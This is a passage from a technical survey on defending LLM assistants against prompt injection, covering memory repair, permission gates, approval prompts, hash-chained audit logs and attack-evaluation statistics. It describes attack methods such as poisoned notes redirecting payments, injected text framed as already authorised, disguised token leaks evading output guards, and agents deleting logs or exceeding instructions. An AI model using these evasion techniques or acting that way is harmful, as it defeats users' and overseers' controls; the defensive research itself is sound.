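In a test with invented personal facts, an assistant running GPT-5 nano with ordinary memory could still answer 98.5% of questions about facts it had been told to forget. With DeLLM, it could answer only 2.5% of those questions, and it still answered every question about the other facts. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 nano, deleting all messages with a similar meaning matched DeLLM's removal rate only by removing so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

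The order of repair also matters, because an assistant could keep acting on old entries if they stayed available during the repair. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first withdraws every affected entry, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and returns an entry to use only after it passes a check. Six existing memory systems, which have no such procedure, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected entries in use after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced.

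MemoRepair left no affected entries in use, but it restored only a minority of them. After deletions, it brought back 22.4% of the derived entries that were candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more (24.6% and 5.5%). MemoRepair also needs a nearly perfect graph of which entries came from which. When 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use, because one missing link can hide every entry further down the chain. If the software failed to record that note 4 came from note 3, the assistant would keep sending invoices to the attacker after the clean-up.

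Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 included a way to roll memory back. Cleaning the store is also not enough if the assistant is still running, because it may already have worked the bad text into its current plan and cached data (*Forgetting Without Restarting*, 2026). The designer should also stop such sessions or rebuild their contexts, and tell the user which emails and payments relied on the withdrawn notes, because repairing the memory can't undo them.

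## Permission checks, human approval and audit records

Nobody can recall an email once the assistant has sent it, so the last chance to stop it is after a model proposes it and before the software sends it. A permission check at that point receives the tool call with its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". To work as a reference monitor, the check must cover every call, and the model must not be able to change the check.

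### Why the check belongs outside the model's context

If a model decides which actions are safe, the decision depends on the model and on how the case is worded. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) asked three models about 99 actions that a rule-based gate denies, putting each case to each model five times. Going by each model's most common answer, the models would have carried out 24.2%, 4.0% and 52.5% of the actions immediately, and would have asked a person about most of the others. Rewriting the cases for another operating system changed between five and nine answers per model. Jing reached the models through a third-party service that did not prove which models had answered, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular model. The gate reads only the proposed action, so it gives the same answer whichever model proposed it.

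*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) runs the permission check in a separate process that the model can't read or modify. Fokou tested it by bypassing the model and sending hostile tool calls straight to the check, as though an attacker already controlled everything the model wrote. The default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false alarms, and the strictest settings blocked all of them. These are the designer's own tests, but they rightly measure whether the check still works once the model is compromised, when a safety instruction in the prompt would block none of the attacks.

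### One rule for the mail component

Like FIDES, the system in Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) checks the decision to act and each field of a tool call separately. For example, the system lets an agent use the log of a failed software build to identify which file to fix, and quote the log in a comment, but not use it to choose the tool or mark a change as approved.

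For the venue task, the mail component's rule could look like this:

```
send_mail(to, subject, body, attachments)

DENY   if the plan contains no email step, or that step has already run
DENY   if "to" has any source except the user's request and the address book
DENY   if "subject" differs from the one in the plan
DENY   if the message contains attachments, links or images
DENY   if "body" has any source except the contract and the venue's website
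ASK    if the user has not approved this exact text for this recipient
ALLOW  otherwise
```

The first line holds the assistant to its fixed plan, the second prevents the page from choosing the recipient, and the fourth stops data from leaking through remote images. The ASK line covers the two exceptions the task needs, releasing the contract's terms and endorsing the website's text. None of the lines can verify that the comparison is true.

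### Fixed rules, learned patterns and a layer underneath

Progent, an earlier system, uses fixed rules that a developer writes in a small special-purpose language to specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a case that such rules handle badly. Some users of an office assistant ask it to email a colleague called Lily. In other runs, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an injection tells the assistant to send Lily a message. A list of permitted recipients that includes Lily lets the attack through, while a list without her blocks the legitimate emails.

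Agent-Sentry also considers where each value came from. It makes up to three checks:

1. A small trained classifier looks at the sequence of tool calls and the source of every argument, without interpreting the text. It allows or blocks the clear cases.
2. For unclear cases, ordinary code looks up sensitive values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier legitimate runs. A familiar value from a trusted source passes.
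3. A model acting as judge decides the rest. It compares the action with the user's request and reads short excerpts of the untrusted text involved.

In the calendar case, Lily's address comes from a tool result and the request mentions no email, so the judge blocks the message. On Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. When they replaced the trained classifier with hand-written patterns, 31.0% did.

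The table shows the share of attacks blocked, then the share of legitimate runs allowed. It counts only attacks that succeeded against an unprotected agent. AgentDyn is a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

| System | Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 97.7% / 69.2% | 88.4% / 93.7% |
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 96.8% / 96.4% | 91.2% / 69.1% |
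| Agent-Sentry, hand-written patterns | 95.3% / 89.3% | 93.2% / 87.1% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | 99.3% / 31.0% |

Progent's competitors ran this comparison using one Progent policy per agent. A separate policy for each task could have handled Lily without a judge, as the first line of the venue rule does. Agent-Sentry's trained version needs many examples of normal use, but the two public benchmarks supplied only 126 legitimate runs, and it blocked almost a third of them.

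Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from. The software checks some of these reports against the source texts, but an attacker who influences the model may influence the reports too. CaMeL's interpreter records sources itself, which is safer. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge won't reliably detect a fake invoice that looks genuine except for the account number.

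Rules and provenance checks both examine a tool call's declared action. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that a tool can start another program that does something else, which a check of the tool's arguments would miss. Most security software for agents also runs in the same process as the agent. AgentKernel is a design for a compulsory layer between agents and the operating system. It controls who is acting, what may enter the context, what memory may keep and what tools may do. For tools, it compares the permission the agent received with the files and network connections the program actually requests.

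The operating system alone could not do this job, because it cannot distinguish saving a poisoned note from saving a good one. Zou and colleagues support their design with a security analysis and a comparison with other products. These give good reasons for where to put the check but don't show how many attacks it would stop. In the venue assistant, the mail component is ordinary code with four fields, so the fixed rule and reliable labels are enough, but a component that runs programs also needs the lower layer.

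### What a gate can and cannot know

Jing's gate controls commands on a Linux computer. Before the gate decides whether to allow a command, other software works out what the command would do, including which files it would affect after following any links. A protected file therefore can't go unnoticed when a command to delete it names only a harmless-looking link.

The gate decided all 61 cases in a fixed test table correctly. Since a developer can tune rules to a table, Jing also put 50 deliberate faults into the gate, one at a time, and the tests detected 46 of them. Designers can use the same method to find gaps in their tests even when the gate passes every case.

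Jing then ran 65 scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 scripts had effects that the policy prohibited. The gate prevented all of these effects and still allowed all eight legitimate scripts to run. AppArmor, an access control system built into Linux, let 8 of the 25 through when enforcing the same policy.

The gate returned "ask" 532 times during these tests, all for comments and standard setup lines in the scripts rather than real actions. When Jing treated "ask" as a refusal, the gate blocked every legitimate script and prevented no further harm. Removing those lines before the check solved the problem.

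An earlier version had a more dangerous fault. If a command contained a syntax error, the software passed the gate an empty list of targets, and the gate allowed the command because there was no target to deny. Permission checks should therefore refuse any command they can't interpret.

The gate can't carry information from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system, so it could not assess an email. It can recognise a renamed copy of a program by its contents, but somebody has to maintain the list of known programs. It also checks only whether an action is permitted, not whether the user wants it.

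### Approval as a limited resource

People stop reading permission prompts when they see too many. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of them. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a study with one planted dangerous command, which testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

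Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some probably rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not for security reasons, but they were at least reading the plans. It makes sense to ask the user to approve the plan once, and then ask again only before actions with serious consequences.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an incident that suggests another category. An agent removed a different customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

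A personal assistant could divide actions as follows.

| Kind of action | Response |
|---|---|
| Reading or drafting within the task's permissions | Allow |
| A change that the software can undo | Allow, and keep the earlier version |
| Sending private data to a new recipient, spending money, deleting without a backup, changing another person's records | Ask |
| Changing the assistant's own permissions, sending passwords or keys, altering logs | Deny; a person must do it outside the assistant |

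Ordinary code should write the approval prompt, because a model that has read hostile text could describe the action misleadingly. For the venue task, the prompt should show Dana's full address and the complete message, warn that part of the text comes from an unverified website, and say that the message reveals contract terms and can't be unsent. A prompt that only asks "Allow the assistant to send mail?" leaves out the details the user needs to judge the request.

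An approval should cover only what the user saw. In Jing's system, each approval produces a single-use credential tied to the exact command, its targets and its content. Santos-Grueiro's system does the same for tool calls. If a model changed one sentence of Dana's email after the user approved it, the approval would no longer match. In 400 test runs on software projects, Santos-Grueiro's checks let no unauthorized action through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Enforcing single use takes longer as records accumulate, because Jing's software rereads its whole list each time. This took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries and 218 with 100,000.

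### A model as approver, and separation of duties

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs so that instructions in a hostile page can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up.

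In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In the missed cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, particularly because edits to project files skip the classifier.

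Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should be able to both propose and approve a consequential action. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates. An insider asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. A rule requiring someone else to approve the deletion would have protected the evidence.

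The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second approver helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Several copies of one model that read the same hostile page may all be misled by it. Anthropic's planted-command study shows that adding a person may not help much either. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked six that it had missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so a user who does, and who sees one clear prompt a week, might do better.

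A personal assistant usually has only one person to ask for approval, so the designer has to divide duties among its components. The planner model proposes an email, a permission rule determines whether it can be sent, the mail component sends it, and a separate program writes the log. If the planner model could write to the approval records, it could approve its own plan.

### A record that can settle what happened

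After a successful injection, an ordinary log may contain only what Anthropic calls "a successful, authorized API call". It would show that the assistant emailed Dana, but not why the email said what it did. Suppose Dana reports a week later that the email asked for a £300 deposit to a new account and the money has gone. A fuller record might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the email |
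|---|---|
| Request | The user's exact words, at 14:02 |
| Plan | Open the contract, search for the venue's terms, compare them, send Dana one email |
| Sources | The contract; the web page's address and a saved copy |
| Labels | Recipient: trusted. Body: untrusted and private |
| Rule applied | Mail rule, version 4: no DENY line matched, so the software asked |
| Approval | The user approved this exact text at 14:06, three seconds after the prompt appeared |
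| Result | The mail server accepted the message; fingerprint of the text sent |

An investigator can work backwards from the result.

1. The fingerprint of Dana's copy matches the approved text, so nobody changed the message after approval.
2. The new account number isn't in the request or the contract, but it is in the saved web page.
3. The page's address differs by one letter from the address in the contract. The search had returned an imitation of the venue's site.
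4. The rule accepted text from "the venue's website", but the software had treated the top search result as that website.
5. The prompt showed the request for a deposit, and the user approved it too quickly to have read it.

The designer can now require the site's address to match the contract and search the records for other messages based on the same page. Without the saved copy, the investigation would have stopped at step 2 if the criminals had taken the page down. As with memory entries, the software should record the sources and labels itself.

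### Hash chains and who may write the log

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a hash-chained log, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins the two. If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the value used to compute record 41's fingerprint.

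Metere's enclawed keeps a log in which each record builds on the previous record's fingerprint. It puts each record's fields in a fixed order so that the same record always gives the same fingerprint. It also replaces control characters, because an attacker could otherwise put a line break in a message and make the rest look like a separate record. It queues records because two programs writing at once could both build on the same previous fingerprint and break the chain. When a person approves or refuses an action, enclawed can add that decision to the log.

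A chain can't show whether someone has cut records from the end, because the remaining ones still match. Anyone who can rewrite the file can also change an old record and recalculate every later fingerprint, since the calculation uses no secret. Metere therefore advises sending records to a separate log server or to storage that nobody can overwrite. Keeping the latest fingerprint elsewhere would expose both kinds of tampering.

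An agent with access to a log can erase or forge entries, as happened in Jing's tests. Two of the 65 scripts attacked the experiment's own log. With the gate switched off, one erased the 47 rows already written in that run, and the software started a new log and continued running. The other added a forged row. The six agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

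### Volume, fragments and private data

Agents produce long chains of reasoning and reread large amounts of text, so a complete log grows quickly. The agencies warn that much of it may be repetitive or irrelevant. To limit its size, an assistant can store each document once and refer to it by fingerprint. It should keep full records of actions that send or change something, and shorter records of ordinary reading.

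Audit records also become fragmented when each component keeps its own log. The agencies describe several agents that together approve a wrong payment. Each log covers one small decision, and nobody can establish which component caused the error. The agencies recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents. Every record for a task should also carry the same task number, from the user's request to the final result. Even then, a tool run by another company may do things that the assistant's log does not capture.

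A good audit record holds a lot of private data. The record of Dana's email includes contract terms, an address and the user's own words, so the log becomes a fourth private store alongside files, memory and conversation. If the assistant could search its own log, the venue task would have 4 × 2 = 8 possible routes out instead of 6. The log should carry the labels of everything in it, and the assistant should have no permission to read it.

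Users may also want to delete private data, which would break a chain that contained the data. The designer can put only fingerprints in the chain and keep the contents in a separate encrypted store, so that deleting them leaves the chain intact. Short values need a fingerprint made with a secret key, because anyone could calculate plain fingerprints for all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and find the one that matches. Deletion still destroys evidence, so the designer has to decide how long to keep the contents. If the assistant had deleted the saved web page after three days, nobody could have traced the account number when Dana reported the loss.

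## Testing whether the separation holds and what it costs

Two kinds of evidence can support a claim that text from the venue's website can't determine who receives the user's mail. A structural argument shows that the text can't do so if certain assumptions hold, for instance because ordinary code takes the address only from the address book. Statistical evidence comes from attacking the assistant many times and counting how often the attacks succeed.

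A structural argument covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it can fail if one assumption is false. Measuring the attack success rate can expose a mistake that nobody suspected, but the result applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and even a perfect score can't show that a flow is impossible. Designers need both, and should aim many of their tests at the argument's assumptions.

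Either kind may cover less than a reader expects. Siu and colleagues list four properties of a secure agent: it pursues only authorised goals, each action serves those goals, its instructions come from authenticated sources, and data stays within permission boundaries. A proof that the contract can't reach a stranger covers only the last property.

### Checking the assumptions of a structural argument

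The argument about the venue's website rests on at least four assumptions, and a designer can test each one.

| Assumption | How to check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed plan contains only steps the task needs | List every tool the program could call on any branch | A program that carries out whatever a file tells it to do |
| Labels survive every operation | Pass a labelled value through each operation and inspect the result | Inserting an untrusted value into a sentence removes its label |
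| The permission check and the tool interpret a call in the same way | Write one forbidden call in many forms and send them all to the check | The check reads the first recipient and misses the second |
| Every route passes through the check | Try to reach files and the network from inside each component | Other software fetches a link preview |

Garby and colleagues found the first two failures in CaMeL. In one benchmark task, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the planner model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's text determined which branch ran. The agent had fixed its plan before opening the file, as the design requires, but the plan let the file's author use any of the tools.

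The most direct way to test a permission check is to assume the attacker already controls the model, as Fokou did with Parallax. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran 33 working attack variants against four checks, without using a model, in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. Some variants added a second recipient, imitated a trusted web address or used a file path that led out of the permitted folder.

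| Check | Variants let through, of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task | 1 |

A test with fixed attacks could have missed the difference between the simple and hardened checks. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran an agent on a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, the simple checks let through 21% of attacks and the hardened checks 22%. The rates were similar because the attacks did not vary the form of a call. In a simulation where the attacker tried different forms over 25 attempts, the rates were 85% for the simple checks and 31% for the hardened ones.

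With the strictest check in place, the real model attempted the attacker's action in 84% of runs, and the check let through 7.7%. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the assistant wrote a false statement into a report it was allowed to write. Stricter checks on arguments would not help there, because the action itself was permitted.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A benchmark's attacks usually exist before the defence does. A real attacker can study the defence, try an attack and adjust it based on the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored how close it came to succeeding and used the score to improve the next one. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition.

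| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| Filters that detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
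| Tests using information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Success rates for fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Human attackers together succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test that fails to break a defence doesn't prove it robust.

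None of the 12 defences separated an assistant's components. All of them relied on some model to respond correctly to hostile text, so these results don't show that separation fails too. But they cast doubt on testing with fixed attacks, which is also the source of most published figures for separation designs.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive attack on Progent. In the setup tested, a language model wrote Progent's rules for tool calls and could loosen them during a task. The attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the model to allow it.

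| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. They tested one small model on 24 user tasks with a single hand-written attack. Three runs gave nearly identical averages, so the result is reproducible, but repeating the same tasks doesn't show how Progent would do on others. They also didn't try an attack that used only tools Progent already permitted.

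Some defences that sound structural depend on a model. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes information-flow control for several agents, but its system uses a language model to reconstruct the context. Between 20.9% and 24.5% of attacks succeeded when the attacker hid the data's origin, split the attack between agents or disguised the tools and targets.

Automated attackers are also improving. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents search for injections and share notes on what worked. In each of 100 scenarios, the goal was a tool call unrelated to the user's request but not necessarily harmful, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising harm. Models that had seemed robust in public tests still followed injected instructions, and they resisted less as the attacking model became more capable. The Gemini models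 ran without their external safeguards, so the results show that attackers can still fool the model itself, which separation already assumes.

### Marking the text or removing the ability

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared two kinds of defence, those that mark untrusted text and those that restrict what the agent can do. They gave an agent a made-up secret token and asked it to summarise a hostile web page. GPT-4o did not leak the token under any of ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the page presented the token as a routine part of a request, such as a checksum, the most effective wordings made it leak the token every time.

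They then tested five arrangements on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Arrangement | Attacks that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2% |
| Separate, marked channel for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, trained to ignore instructions in that channel | 32.5% |
| Requests allowed only to a trusted address | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader models | 0% |

The order of the first three arrangements is uncertain, because Rahman and Kim ran each only once, and two identical runs elsewhere in the study gave rates of 31.9% and 40.0%. None of the three came close to stopping the leaks. The last two arrangements each removed something the attack needed. The address list kept the agent from sending anything to the attacker, and using two models meant that the planner never read the page and the reader never had the token.

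Rahman and Kim also tested a standard injection as a control. The ordinary model obeyed it in all 20 attempts and SecAlign in none, so SecAlign was working as intended and its failure on the reworded attacks was not due to a faulty setup.

The two zeros follow from the designs, so the experiment adds little to the structural argument for them. A guard that searched outgoing requests for the token provided a better test. Even after Rahman and Kim extended it to decode several disguised forms of the token, a version in a simple letter-substitution code they hadn't anticipated got past it every time.

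The tasks were easy for a separated system because the agent made one decision per run and its plan didn't depend on the page's contents. The planner and reader models together completed nine of ten legitimate tasks, but jobs with several dependent steps, such as the venue comparison, could fail more often.

### What no successes in 949 trials allows

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. Researchers often use the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, its upper limit is

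*p*ₘₐₓ = *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

If no attack succeeds in AgentDojo's 949 test cases, the upper limit is 3.84 / 952.84, or about 0.4%. A defence that stopped every attack in the test could still fail about once in 250 attempts. A single successful attack widens the range. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a rate of 0.11% for one attack on GPT-5 nano, which is one success in 949, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.59%.

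Attackers can also repeat an attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |

Real attempts are not independent. The table below compares measured results with this formula. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from Narisetty and colleagues, and the others from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

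| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. The lower figures therefore understate the risk for an assistant that contains one of the easy scenarios. An attacker who learns from failures could also do better than the formula predicts.

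Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that making ten attempts instead of one would raise an attack's success rate from 44% to 60% against spotlighting, but leave it at 8% against their strictest check, a structural block. Repetition didn't help against the block because the attack always worked on one of the 13 tasks and never on the other 12.

Test cases can also be related. Garby and colleagues ran 47 combinations of task and attack three times each on three models. With two of the models, their agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs. Treating the runs as independent trials would give an upper limit of 2.7% on the attack success rate for each of those two models. Garby and colleagues counted only the 47 combinations, which gives 7.6%. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse the same attack goals across many tasks, so even an upper limit of 0.4% is optimistic.

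A confidence interval for an attack's success rate applies only to the routes that were tested. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running GPT-5.4-mini identical hostile text in three places. The attack succeeded 8.9% of the time when the text was in a saved file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it was in an error message returned while the agent was working. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that in a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and reached 78.6% by the 200th. A designer should therefore test every route in the component inventory that can carry untrusted content.

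### When the unprotected model already passes

In the workspace setting of Narisetty and colleagues' study, no attack succeeded with or without Progent. The small model answered the user's questions and ignored the planted text, so Progent's 0% attack success rate there is not evidence that it works. The multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues have the same limitation, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection.

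Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that testing with standard attacks can miss an agent's weaknesses. Only 0.2% of 935 standard attacks worked on an unprotected agent running GPT-5.2, and the success rate was also close to zero with every defence they added. They then tried 108 attacks that imitate the format of a tool's own data. For example, the body of a hostile email can contain text that the model mistakes for a second email from a trusted sender. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information.

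These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and between 22.2% and 50.0% of the time with most defences, including CaMeL with no policies and CaMeL with its normal policies. Only CaMeL's strictest label tracking stopped all 108 attacks. Testing with the standard attacks could not have revealed this difference.

Separation is supposed to limit the damage after an injection succeeds, so the test has to include successful injections. A report on a defence should therefore include the attack success rate for the same model without the defence. If that rate is near zero, the tester needs stronger attacks, a model that is easier to fool, or forbidden tool calls sent directly to the permission check.

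### Measuring the cost

To measure cost, a designer can run the same legitimate tasks with the same model, with and without the separation.

| Cost | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tasks | Tasks that only the unprotected version completes | Measuring only under attack, when injections also disrupt the unprotected version |
| Refusals | Legitimate actions blocked, and the rule responsible | Counting them as security successes |
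| Delay | Typical and slowest times, including the user's time | Having software approve every request instantly |
| Tokens | All tokens used, divided by tasks completed | Leaving out failed runs |
| Interruptions | Approval requests per task | Assuming the user always makes the right decision |

Extra model calls and lower utility can compound. With Progent, Narisetty and colleagues' agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, and its utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Together, these imply about 25 times as many calls per completed task.

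Small benchmarks measure utility poorly. In Garby and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, Randori's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of CaMeL without policies. The margins of error were about 19 and 23 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

The failed tasks are also worth reading. TypeGuard, another system that Garby and colleagues cite, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow. A designer might accept losing those tasks, but not ones that fail because a model wrote a faulty program.

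How often an agent refuses legitimate work depends on how its defence recognises danger. Fu and colleagues found that general warnings in the prompt did little to stop attacks, while explicit rules stopped many more but made agents refuse a lot of legitimate work. A check outside the model can even help it complete more tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest check raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's task completion from 50% to 71% because it blocked unauthorised actions the model took by mistake.

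Interrupting people for approval affects security as well as convenience. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval was the only defence against a model controlled by an attacker. A reviewer who never tired and missed one bad request in ten still approved a severe action in 92.6% of runs, because the attacker could keep asking. With a reviewer who did tire, the figure was 100%. Automatically denying every request after the first in each task reduced it to 17.3%, and 95.4% of legitimate tasks still succeeded.

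### Questions to ask about a claim

1. Which data flows or actions does the design prevent, and what can an attacker still do through permitted ones?
2. Does the claim rest on a structural argument, a test or both? If there is an argument, who checked its assumptions?
3. Which security decisions depend on a language model?
4. How often did the same attacks succeed against the same model without the defence?
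5. Did the attackers know the design, and how many attempts did they get?
6. How many different tasks and attacks did the test include, and what is the upper limit of the confidence interval?
7. Did hostile text arrive by every route that the real product has?
8. How many legitimate tasks did the defence lose, and what did each completed task cost in time, tokens and approvals?

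## Why general-purpose assistants are the hardest case

A government system for classified information had a fixed purpose, such as encrypting messages or tracking spare parts. Its documents were already classified, its users had clearances and training, and someone other than the user wrote the rules. A person who sets up a general assistant at home usually has unlabelled files, no security training and nobody else to write the rules. They may also use the assistant for unrelated tasks, such as comparing contracts and ordering groceries. Stanley and colleagues give the example of Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects the Gemini assistant to a user's mail, files and search history.

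Separation works best when somebody knows in advance which steps a task needs, who may receive the data and what each tool does. Everyday requests often leave these things open until the assistant has started work.

### The next step depends on what the assistant reads

*Trident* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to email Jane that the user is running 15 minutes late specifies the whole task. A request to finish the catering tasks in Jane's email specifies the sender and the subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions. In this last case, no rule can always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's, because the user has asked for whatever the email contains.

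In *Trident*'s main example, Jane, the user's manager, forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The user tells the assistant to handle the requests in it, pay from the team account and let Jane know. An attacker has added two sentences to the email, one giving new bank details for the caterer and the other requesting the list of attendees with their dietary and access needs. A plan written before the assistant opened the email would block both, but it couldn't complete the task, because the caterer's requests are only in the email.

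To judge an action correctly, a system would have to identify which text the model was following when it proposed the action. Siu and colleagues define a function that would do this, but they present it as an ideal. The function would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network, and a perfect version may not exist.

Plans also fail when nobody is attacking. Xiang and colleagues point out that a missing software package can break a fixed plan, and that someone debugging a program can't list in advance which files the assistant will need to read or change. They conclude that a general agent has to revise its plan and permissions as it works, which gives outside text a chance to influence both.

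### The purpose changes mid-conversation

Suppose the user reads the comparison of the venue's cancellation terms and writes, "Cancel it, then, and find somewhere cheaper near my mother's." The comparison required access to one contract and one website, but the new request requires the mother's address, several new websites and permission to send a cancellation. With only its earlier permissions, the assistant can't do the job. If it had received enough permissions for both jobs at the start, a hostile page could have made it misuse them during the comparison.

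A designer can give each task its own permissions, but users don't say when one task ends and another begins. Trident discards any extra permissions at the end of a task and treats everything that earlier tasks wrote as untrusted. The saved comparison would therefore be untrusted when the user wanted to act on it, even if it was accurate.

GAAP handles a change of purpose better because the user's choices about who may have which data carry over to later tasks. However, Stanley and colleagues expect users to keep private facts out of their requests, for instance by writing "given my age" and letting the software look up the age. This is reasonable to ask of trained staff, but many people at home would forget.

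### What the assistant may share depends on the relationship

A user who is about to have an operation asks the assistant to tell people that they'll be away next week. A close friend might expect to hear the reason, while the user's manager may need only the dates. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, so fixed filters aren't enough here. Security levels don't help much either, because neither the friend nor the manager has the higher clearance. Compartments could keep medical details from the manager, but they wouldn't account for why information is being shared. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which a company may need to deliver a parcel but not to answer a question about a product.

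Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as information flowing in ways appropriate to its context. *Privacy Conductor* describes a flow by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the conditions for sharing it. Software could check a rule written in these terms, but somebody would have to write rules for each user's friendships, jobs and family. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that even two people in the same situation may want different rules.

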